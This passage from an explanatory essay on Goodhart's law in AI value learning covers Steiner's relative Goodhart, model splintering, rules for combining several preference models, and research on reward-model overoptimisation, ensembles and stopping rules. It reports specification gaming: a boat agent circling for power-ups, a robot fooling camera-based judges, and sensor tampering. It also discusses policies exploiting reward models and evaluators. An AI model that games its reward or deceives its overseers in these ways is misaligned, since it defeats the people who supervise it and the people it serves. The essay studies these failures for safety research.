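| 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 100 | 100 | −20 | 120 |

An assistant that maximises the steady model's score will keep freeing up time. At 100 hours, the score is 100 under the steady model and −20 under the peak model. We can see that the models conflict, and calculate the gap exactly, without assuming that either is true. Steiner considers this the main advantage of the restatement, since a designer can always compare two models but can never compare a model with V.

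Steiner uses the term *domain of validity* for the range in which acceptable models roughly agree. In this example, the range runs up to about 40 hours.

The size of the gap is meaningful only if both models use the same scale, and Steiner accepts that comparing preferences across models is an unsolved problem. Here, the two models give identical values up to 40 hours, so their shared history sets the scale. Models with no such overlap would be harder to compare. Even without a common scale, we could see that an extra hour beyond 40 is an improvement according to one model and a loss according to the other.

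### When the old form is good enough

Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game called Coast Runners and used the game's score as its reward. The agent learned to score more by driving in a circle and repeatedly collecting the same three power-ups. Its boat kept crashing, caught fire, and never finished the race.

Absolute Goodhart handles this case well. If asked beforehand what they wanted, the researchers would presumably have described a boat that finishes quickly. They were wrong about what the agent would do. A model in which they wanted a burning boat would fit the program they wrote, but it would fit poorly with everything else they said and did. Because all the reasonable models give the researchers the same values here, we can treat those values as V and lose nothing. The same is true of the dolphin trainers, and of a robot mentioned in *Goodhart: Endgame*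 that was supposed to pick up a ball but instead fooled its human judges by putting its hand between the ball and the camera.

An imperfect proxy can also work well if the agent has few options. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, an agent trained on the score learns to play very well. Bricks further back earn more points, so the agent favours them even when a human player would rather finish the round sooner. But within the game, it has no way to score highly while playing terribly.

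### When models conflict

Absolute Goodhart is less useful when the problem is how a system settles conflicts between preferences. Steiner imagines an AI system that faces many moral questions on which human intuitions are evenly balanced, and always picks the answer that leads to more paperclips. If the options really are tied in V, neither choice loses any V, so Absolute Goodhart gives no reason to object. Yet most people would object to a system that settled their dilemmas this way.

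Steiner also gives the example of a person who likes both dancing and the taste of sugar. A system might combine these preferences by keeping the person at home, eating sugar all day. This would satisfy one of the person's real preferences, but the person would reject this way of weighing the two.

People may also object to how a system models them even when they can't judge its conclusions. Suppose an AI system decides that people should have their minds copied into computers by a process that destroys their brains. Whether somebody finds this acceptable might depend on which books they read first, so they have no settled preference for the system to violate. They still have reason to distrust the system if it reached its decision by treating them only as objects that press a "like" button.

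Someone who believes in V could include all of this in it. V might, for example, give a low value to futures in which paperclips break ties or a machine models people in a way they reject. That would deal with the examples, but V would then have to cover every possible way of interpreting and combining a person's preferences. Relative Goodhart needs only the objections people actually have, which Steiner treats as meta-preferences.

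### Model splintering

Armstrong reached a similar idea by thinking about what happens to concepts when the world changes. He uses *model splintering* for cases where features and concepts that work in one model of the world fail in another. For example, people once treated honour as a single thing, but it has since split into several narrower ideas, and it isn't obvious which of them someone who valued honour should now care about. He calls it *value splintering* when a person's values or an AI system's goals stop making sense for this reason.

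In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI system is rewarded for low readings on carbon dioxide detectors around the world. Low readings normally mean there is less carbon dioxide in the air. If the system tampers with the detectors, "low carbon dioxide" splits into two concepts, low readings and low levels in the air. This is also an example of causal Goodhart, and Armstrong counts Goodhart problems among the many AI safety problems that involve splintering. Steiner credits him with the idea that Goodhart's law is model splintering for values.

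But splintering can also happen without an optimiser. If the person with 40 free hours retired and had 100, the steady and peak models would diverge just as much as if an assistant had cleared the calendar. Relative Goodhart is the special case in which somebody's pursuit of one model causes the split. It is more dangerous because an optimiser looks for extreme situations, whereas ordinary life only occasionally leads to them.

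Armstrong also wants to avoid judging a system by an ideal. He thinks researchers spend too much effort on how well a model approximates a perfect one and too little on how to carry values over from one imperfect model to the next.

### Is this just uncertainty about true values?

A sceptic could say that the steady and peak models are two hypotheses about what free time is truly worth to the person, and that an assistant should give each a probability and maximise the expected value. Suppose it gives the steady model a probability of 60%. At 40 hours, the expected value is 40. At 168 hours, the whole week, the steady model gives 168 and the peak model gives −88, so the expected value is 0.6 × 168 − 0.4 × 88 = 65.6. The assistant will therefore clear the entire week, although the person has never had more than 40 free hours and the result is a disaster under the peak model.

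For Steiner, neither model is the truth, so the 60% isn't the probability of anything. The assistant needs some other reason to favour one model over another. People may prefer that the assistant avoid situations where reasonable models of them conflict.

However, someone who believes in true values can be cautious too. The history stops at 40 hours, so a careful statistician would consider many other ways the curve could continue and would distrust any estimate far beyond the data. Steiner accepts something close to this in a discussion of curve fitting. Models that fit the same points agree near those points and diverge further away, so correcting for the resulting overestimates means staying near the data. A reader replying to Steiner's *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* described the sequence as the ordinary scientific practice of not trusting a model outside the range where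 experiments support it.

So there are other reasons for caution in unfamiliar situations, and the restatement makes more difference to what an assistant should do next. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't described in enough detail from preferences that are fundamentally underdefined. Under absolute Goodhart, every disagreement is of the first kind. In that case, an assistant should seek more information. For example, it could offer the person a month with 60 free hours a week and see how they like it. If the preferences are underdefined, no amount of information will settle the matter, and the assistant needs an acceptable way to resolve the ambiguity.

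The two views also differ about what a cautious assistant gives up. If there are true values, a week of 168 free hours might be wonderful, and an assistant that avoids it could be missing something. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner argues that the idea that people have preferences breaks down in the strange situations where models of us disagree, and denies that a paradise is hidden there. This seems too strong for the person with free time, who could presumably have clear opinions about a week with 60 free hours after trying one. It is more plausible for changes that alter the person as well as their schedule.

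Steiner also argues that Relative Goodhart makes value learning look more achievable, because a system only has to land in "the fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us", a much bigger target than V. This removes the impossible requirement to find V, but an assistant can still do harm by pursuing one acceptable model too far. The steady model fits everything the person has done, so it may well be in the blob, and an assistant that maximises it still clears the whole week.

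### Does the law need true values at all?

The commenter on Steiner's introductory essay who doubted that unavoidable choices show there are no true values also defended the old form of Goodhart's law. The commenter regards the law as an impossibility result, and argued that anyone proving a task impossible should grant as many favourable assumptions as they can, including the existence of V. The commenter concluded that if proxies are dangerous even when people have true values, the lack of true values can only make the difficulty worse, or at least different.

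This is a good reason to keep using V in warnings about AI. Anyone who proposes to find people's true values and maximise them already assumes that such values exist, so the law applies to the proposal on its own terms. It has less force against Steiner, who isn't aiming for V. Assuming that V exists makes the task easier, but it also provides the standard by which the result counts as a failure. Without V, we need another standard before we can say that anything has gone wrong.

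The statistical part of Goodhart's law doesn't depend on true values. Goodhart's original version was only about a pattern in data. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* likewise starts from a statistical relationship between two random variables, neither of which has to be anyone's true values. True values matter only for the further claim that the result is bad.

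Even that claim can hold without a single V. Neth shows that optimizing a proxy will eventually make things worse than they were at the start if some feature the proxy leaves out starts above its minimum, and every state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the starting state. These conditions require only a ranking of states, which may be incomplete, and not a unique utility function.

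We can therefore run Neth's argument separately for each acceptable model. In the example of happiness and beauty, suppose the models disagree about w, the weight of happiness relative to beauty. A state with happiness x and beauty y is then worth wx + y. The optimiser starts with 3 of each, which is worth 3w + 3, and ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is worth 4.25w. The end is worse than the start whenever w is less than about 2.4.

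If happiness has less than 2.4 times the weight of beauty in every acceptable model, then maximising happiness alone has made things worse under all of them, even though none of them is the true one. If happiness has more than 2.4 times the weight of beauty in some acceptable models, the same outcome is an improvement under those models.

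## Should optimisation stop where acceptable models disagree?

Steiner thinks an assistant should usually hold back from a change when acceptable models of a person disagree about whether it is an improvement, and keep the world within the domain of validity, where those models roughly agree.

The models have to agree about preferences as well as behaviour. The default-bias and default-taste models predict the same lunch orders, but when the curry is ticked they disagree about which lunch is better for the person. The menu with the curry ticked is therefore outside their domain of validity, even though the person sees it every weekday.

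### Ten models and two meals

In Steiner's example, someone looking for the best possible meal has ten models of a person's tastes. Nine of them give a strange meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth gives it 1,000 out of 10. Suppose there is also a familiar meal that gets 7 from all ten. The table shows how four rules for combining the models would score the two meals.

| Rule | Strange meal | Familiar meal | Choice |
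|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 101.8 | 7 | Strange |
| Median | 2 | 7 | Familiar |
| Minimum | 2 | 7 | Familiar |
| Mean minus 0.01 × variance | −794.6 | 7 | Familiar |

One model outweighs the other nine under the mean because its rating is so large. The last rule penalises disagreement. The strange meal's ratings have a variance of about 89,640, so even a penalty of about 0.001 per unit of variance is enough to favour the familiar meal.

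The median isn't always cautious, though. Suppose six models give a mushroom dish a score of 9 and four give it −1,000 because of the risk of poisoning. The median score is 9, so an assistant using the median would serve it instead of the familiar meal. The mean is −394.6, so averaging is safer here.

Averaging also assumes that a point means the same thing in every model. *value learning in the absence of ground truth* describes this difficulty for two people who both want the last cookie. Bob says it would give him 3.5 units of happiness and Alice says 1, but they may use different units, so Alice may still enjoy it more. The post discusses Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms's view that people settle such cases by convention.

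We may need a convention for the ten models too. If we rescale each model's ratings so that the worse of the two meals gets 0 and the better one gets 10, the strange meal averages 1 and the familiar one 9. The familiar meal now has the higher mean, although each model still ranks the two meals as it did before. A rule that required unanimity, as P* does for a person's choices, would leave the two meals unranked.

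### Choosing how cautious to be

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all versions of one formula:

score = −t × ln(average of e^(−r/t))

Here r is a model's rating, and t is a tolerance for disagreement. A very large t gives the mean rating, and a t close to zero gives the lowest rating. The strange meal scores 3.1 when t is 10, 12.5 when t is 100 and 67.2 when t is 1,000. The familiar meal scores 7 whatever t is, so the assistant switches to the strange meal when t rises above about 47.

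The variance penalty matches the formula exactly if the ratings follow a bell curve, but the strange meal's ratings are far from bell-shaped. At t = 100, the penalty version gives the meal a score of −346.4, although none of the ten models gives it less than 2. Hahami and colleagues warn that the penalty can be too pessimistic in this way when t is small.

They derive the cautious formula by imagining an adversary who shifts weight towards the low ratings and is penalised for doing so. They also derive an optimistic version, which shifts weight towards the high ratings. With t = 100, the optimistic version gives the strange meal a score of about 770. The mathematics doesn't determine which version an assistant should use.

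### Can someone who believes in true values be cautious?

Steiner thinks averaging the ten models' ratings is right only if the models are guesses at one true model. Steiner would not want an assistant to act on one model's very high rating when other reasonable models give no clear rating, and thinks this preference makes no sense for someone who believes in a single true model.

That seems too strong, since a believer can also distrust estimates that go far beyond the data, as in the example of the hundred hours of free time. If we cap the tenth model's rating at 10, the strange meal's average rating is only 2.8.

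A believer could also accept the ratings and still dislike the gamble. If the value of a meal is the logarithm of its rating, the strange meal is worth 1.31 on average and the familiar one 1.95. Steiner could reply that a true utility function already includes a person's attitude to risk, so taking logarithms would count it twice. This is correct, but the assistant would first have to know that the ratings measure utility in that sense.

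Denying that there are true values doesn't make anyone cautious either. An adventurous eater might want an assistant to pursue every rating of 1,000, and Steiner would have to count that as a meta-preference like any other. A person's beliefs about true values therefore don't determine whether an assistant should average or be careful, but they do affect what could justify less caution. A believer should become less cautious as evidence for the tenth model accumulates, whereas Steiner could also become less cautious because the person wants to take more risks.

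### Optimising against several reward models

Researchers have tested similar rules on the reward models used to train language models. If developers optimise a language model too strongly for the reward model's score, its answers eventually get worse while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this in 2023 by replacing human raters with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on those labels. When they optimised against a proxy, the gold score typically rose for a while and then fell. Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

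Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with ensembles of five proxies in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They also ran a version with a quarter of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement between human raters. One of their optimisation methods was to generate up to 12,500 answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score.

Ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single proxy by about 30% when the labels were correct, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. The minimum and the variance penalty prevented overoptimisation in both cases, but the mean did not when some labels were wrong.

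Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for departing from the language model's original behaviour. With a single proxy, the researchers needed a penalty 20 times as large, and performance suffered.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models on the same data, five from each of five differently initialised base models. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar data. For judging summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when picking the best of 16 summaries, two reward models with different base models disagreed more than half the time.

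These models had been nearly interchangeable, but they disagreed more as training optimised one of them and moved the language model away from its original behaviour. This is much like leaving a domain of validity.

Ensembles helped, especially when their members had different base models. Unlike Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum of the members' scores worked less well than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation. They also found errors that no ensemble removed, because all its reward models scored them highly. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic layouts.

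The two studies are easier to reconcile if we distinguish noise from bias. The wrong labels that Coste and colleagues added were noise, so different proxies could learn different errors from them. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human judgements, which may contain biases that every reward model learns.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse shared mistakes mathematically. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part that all judges share and a part of its own. If these parts are independent, the average score of J judges has an error with variance

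shared variance + (individual variance / J).

If the shared error and each judge's individual error both have variance 1, the average error of five judges has variance 1.2, and that of a hundred judges has variance 1.01. Adding judges can't bring it below 1. Disagreement between the judges reflects only their individual errors, so it can't be used to detect the shared one.

They also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If five judges all overrate long answers by one point, their scores are the same as if long answers really were one point better. Detecting the error therefore takes outside evidence, such as a check on whether the answers are correct.

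Afrin and Shihab tested panels of up to five judges on school mathematics problems, where answers can be checked. In one comparison, five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 problems. Selecting the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer on 12 problems, compared with 13 for the highest minimum score and 9 for the best single judge. No rule for combining the scores was reliably better than the mean. In a separate test, four judges provided only about as much independent information as 1.5 fully independent judges would.

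*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the cautious approach by applying a worst-case rule to a method that trains language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. However, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on a fixed set of data can make models exploit errors in the reward model more when they continue learning afterwards.

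These experiments offer only limited support for Steiner's proposal, because members of an ensemble usually share their data and always share a model of the human rater. If raters are biased towards long answers, for example, five standard reward models trained on their votes will all learn the bias. The five would agree closely, so an assistant optimised only where they agree would still learn to write long answers.

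*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the exploitation of reward models as decision-making with a misspecified model. If all the models in an ensemble make the same wrong assumption about raters, comparing them won't reveal the error. To test whether optimisation should stop where models of the human disagree, researchers would need reward models that make different assumptions about which judgements are mistakes, and none of these experiments included such models.

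### Stopping before anything gets worse

Karwowski and colleagues instead used one proxy and a limit on how wrong it could be. In 19.3% of their 30,400 tests in small simulated environments, optimising the proxy first increased the true reward and later reduced it. They proved that an optimiser can avoid the later drop by stopping early, given the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward.

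We can picture behaviour as a point in space, and each reward function as a direction in which behaviour improves. Suppose moving straight in the proxy's direction gains 1 unit of proxy reward per step. When the optimiser reaches a limit on what is possible, it has to turn. If it turns by 60°, it gains only 0.5 units per step. Its path is then at right angles to a reward function 30° away from the proxy on the other side, so that reward stays the same, and any sharper turn would reduce it. If θ is 30°, the optimiser should therefore stop when its gain per step falls below 0.5. In general, it should stop when the gain falls below sin θ times the gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction.

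This rule prevented the decline in every test. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the optimiser stops as soon as reward would fall under any reward function within the angle, even if the true reward would have kept rising. If someone sets θ too low, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

Karwowski and colleagues assume there is a true reward, but we can reinterpret their result without one. If every acceptable model is within an angle θ of the proxy, the optimiser stops before the next step would be a loss under any of them. This makes Steiner's idea precise, at least for models that fit within such an angle.

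Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimising a general-purpose AI system becomes harmful, and they call for a principled limit on such optimisation. The stopping theorem doesn't refute them, because it applies only if somebody supplies θ. Comparing models of a person could help estimate θ, but only if the comparison includes models that differ in the ways that matter.

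### What caution costs

A rule that penalises all disagreement can reject obvious improvements. Suppose all ten models give an untreated illness a score of 1, nine give its cure 50, and the tenth gives it 5,000. A variance penalty of 0.01 would reject the cure because the models disagree so much about how good it is, even though all ten score it above the untreated illness. A more sensible rule stops where models disagree about whether the next step is an improvement, as the minimum and the stopping theorem do in different ways.

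Even that version favours the status quo. Under the override model, the addict gains whenever they abstain instead of using heroin, and under the pressure model they lose by the same amount. No change to the addict's heroin use is an improvement under both models, so an assistant that required one would leave the addict's behaviour as it is. Under the override model, this allows serious harm to continue. The assistant has avoided choosing between the models, but in each situation the outcome is still better under one model than under the other.

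New technology creates a further difficulty. Steiner had said that people shouldn't trust their own judgements in strange situations, certainly not in situations chosen because those judgements would be strange, and that a trustworthy AI system would avoid such situations. In a discussion under *Goodhart: Endgame*, a commenter agreed that deliberately chosen cases are very problematic, but pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if we want AI systems to invent things.

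Steiner's answer works for the strange meal, which an optimiser found by searching for an extreme rating. It doesn't help an assistant that has no familiar option to fall back on. Another commenter suggested using disagreement between models to judge which options are safe, and exploring a little beyond them to find more. The assistant could offer one mouthful of the strange meal, and the person's reaction might bring the ten models closer together. This approach is good for meals and free time but poor for irreversible changes.

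Someone also has to decide which models to include. Under the minimum, any one model can rule out a meal by giving it a low enough score. If we add an eleventh model that gives −1,000 to everything except plain rice, the assistant will serve plain rice every day. If we remove the tenth, the conflict over the strange meal disappears.

Steiner would admit models that predict a person well relative to the model's size and that fit the person's own wishes about how to be modelled, and accepts that this is circular. Steiner also challenges anyone with a favourite method for detecting true values to write down how it models people, explain why that way is good, and compare it with reasonable alternatives. Designers can do the same for the models they admit. This will let other people see which exclusions changed the assistant's decision, though it won't make the list of models neutral.

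### Supervision, impact limits and imitation

In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner assesses three broad approaches to AI safety by asking much the same questions about each. The table summarises the answers.

| Question | Human supervision | Limits on large effects | Imitation of human thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover a wide range of human values? | Yes, with unlimited effort from supervisors | It leaves this to other techniques | Yes |
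| Can people say how they want to be modelled? | Perhaps | Only within a narrow range | Partly, though perhaps where it matters most |
| Does it avoid pushing the world into unfamiliar states? | Usually | Yes | It relies on imitated human judgement |
| Does it avoid obviously bad outcomes? | Yes, while people understand the system's actions | It does little about bad outcomes in familiar situations | Somewhat better than people do |

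Supervision often works if people put enough effort into it. The dolphin trainers could have inspected the whole pool before handing out each fish, which would have made hoarding rubbish pointless. Supervisors need checks that are harder to fool than to satisfy honestly. Steiner expects this to work slowly while people understand what the system is doing, and to fail dramatically when they don't. Tools that explain the system's reasoning may help, but somebody has to learn how people want things explained, which raises many of the same problems as value learning. Supervisors who only rate proposed plans may have little chance to say how they want the system to reason about them.

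Limits on large effects come closest to the advice to stay where models agree. One method, called a quantiliser, picks at random from the best of a set of ordinary plans. With 1,000 plans and a cutoff of 1%, it would choose one of the top ten. It therefore has little tendency to seek out a plan that scores highly only because of a flaw in the scoring. Steiner thinks quantilisers avoid such plans but are too weak for problems that people find hard, and that mild optimisation becomes much less mild when repeated.

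Designers might use one technique to limit large effects and another to prevent ordinary harm. Steiner doubts that this combination can accommodate meta-preferences, because people may have preferences about how the whole system operates. People can easily adjust the settings of an impact limit, but doing so can't turn it into a completely different method.

Steiner is most favourable to imitation, meaning a system that reproduces how people think as well as what they do, but faster, for longer and better. Such a system would also reproduce human caution about extreme situations. Steiner argues that it would not contain a person's true values, because there is no human utility function to put in it, and that designers would still have to decide what counts as better reasoning. Steiner mainly worries that, to compete with other AI systems, designers would have to extend the imitation so far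 beyond ordinary human thought that its behaviour might no longer reflect the values of the people it imitates.
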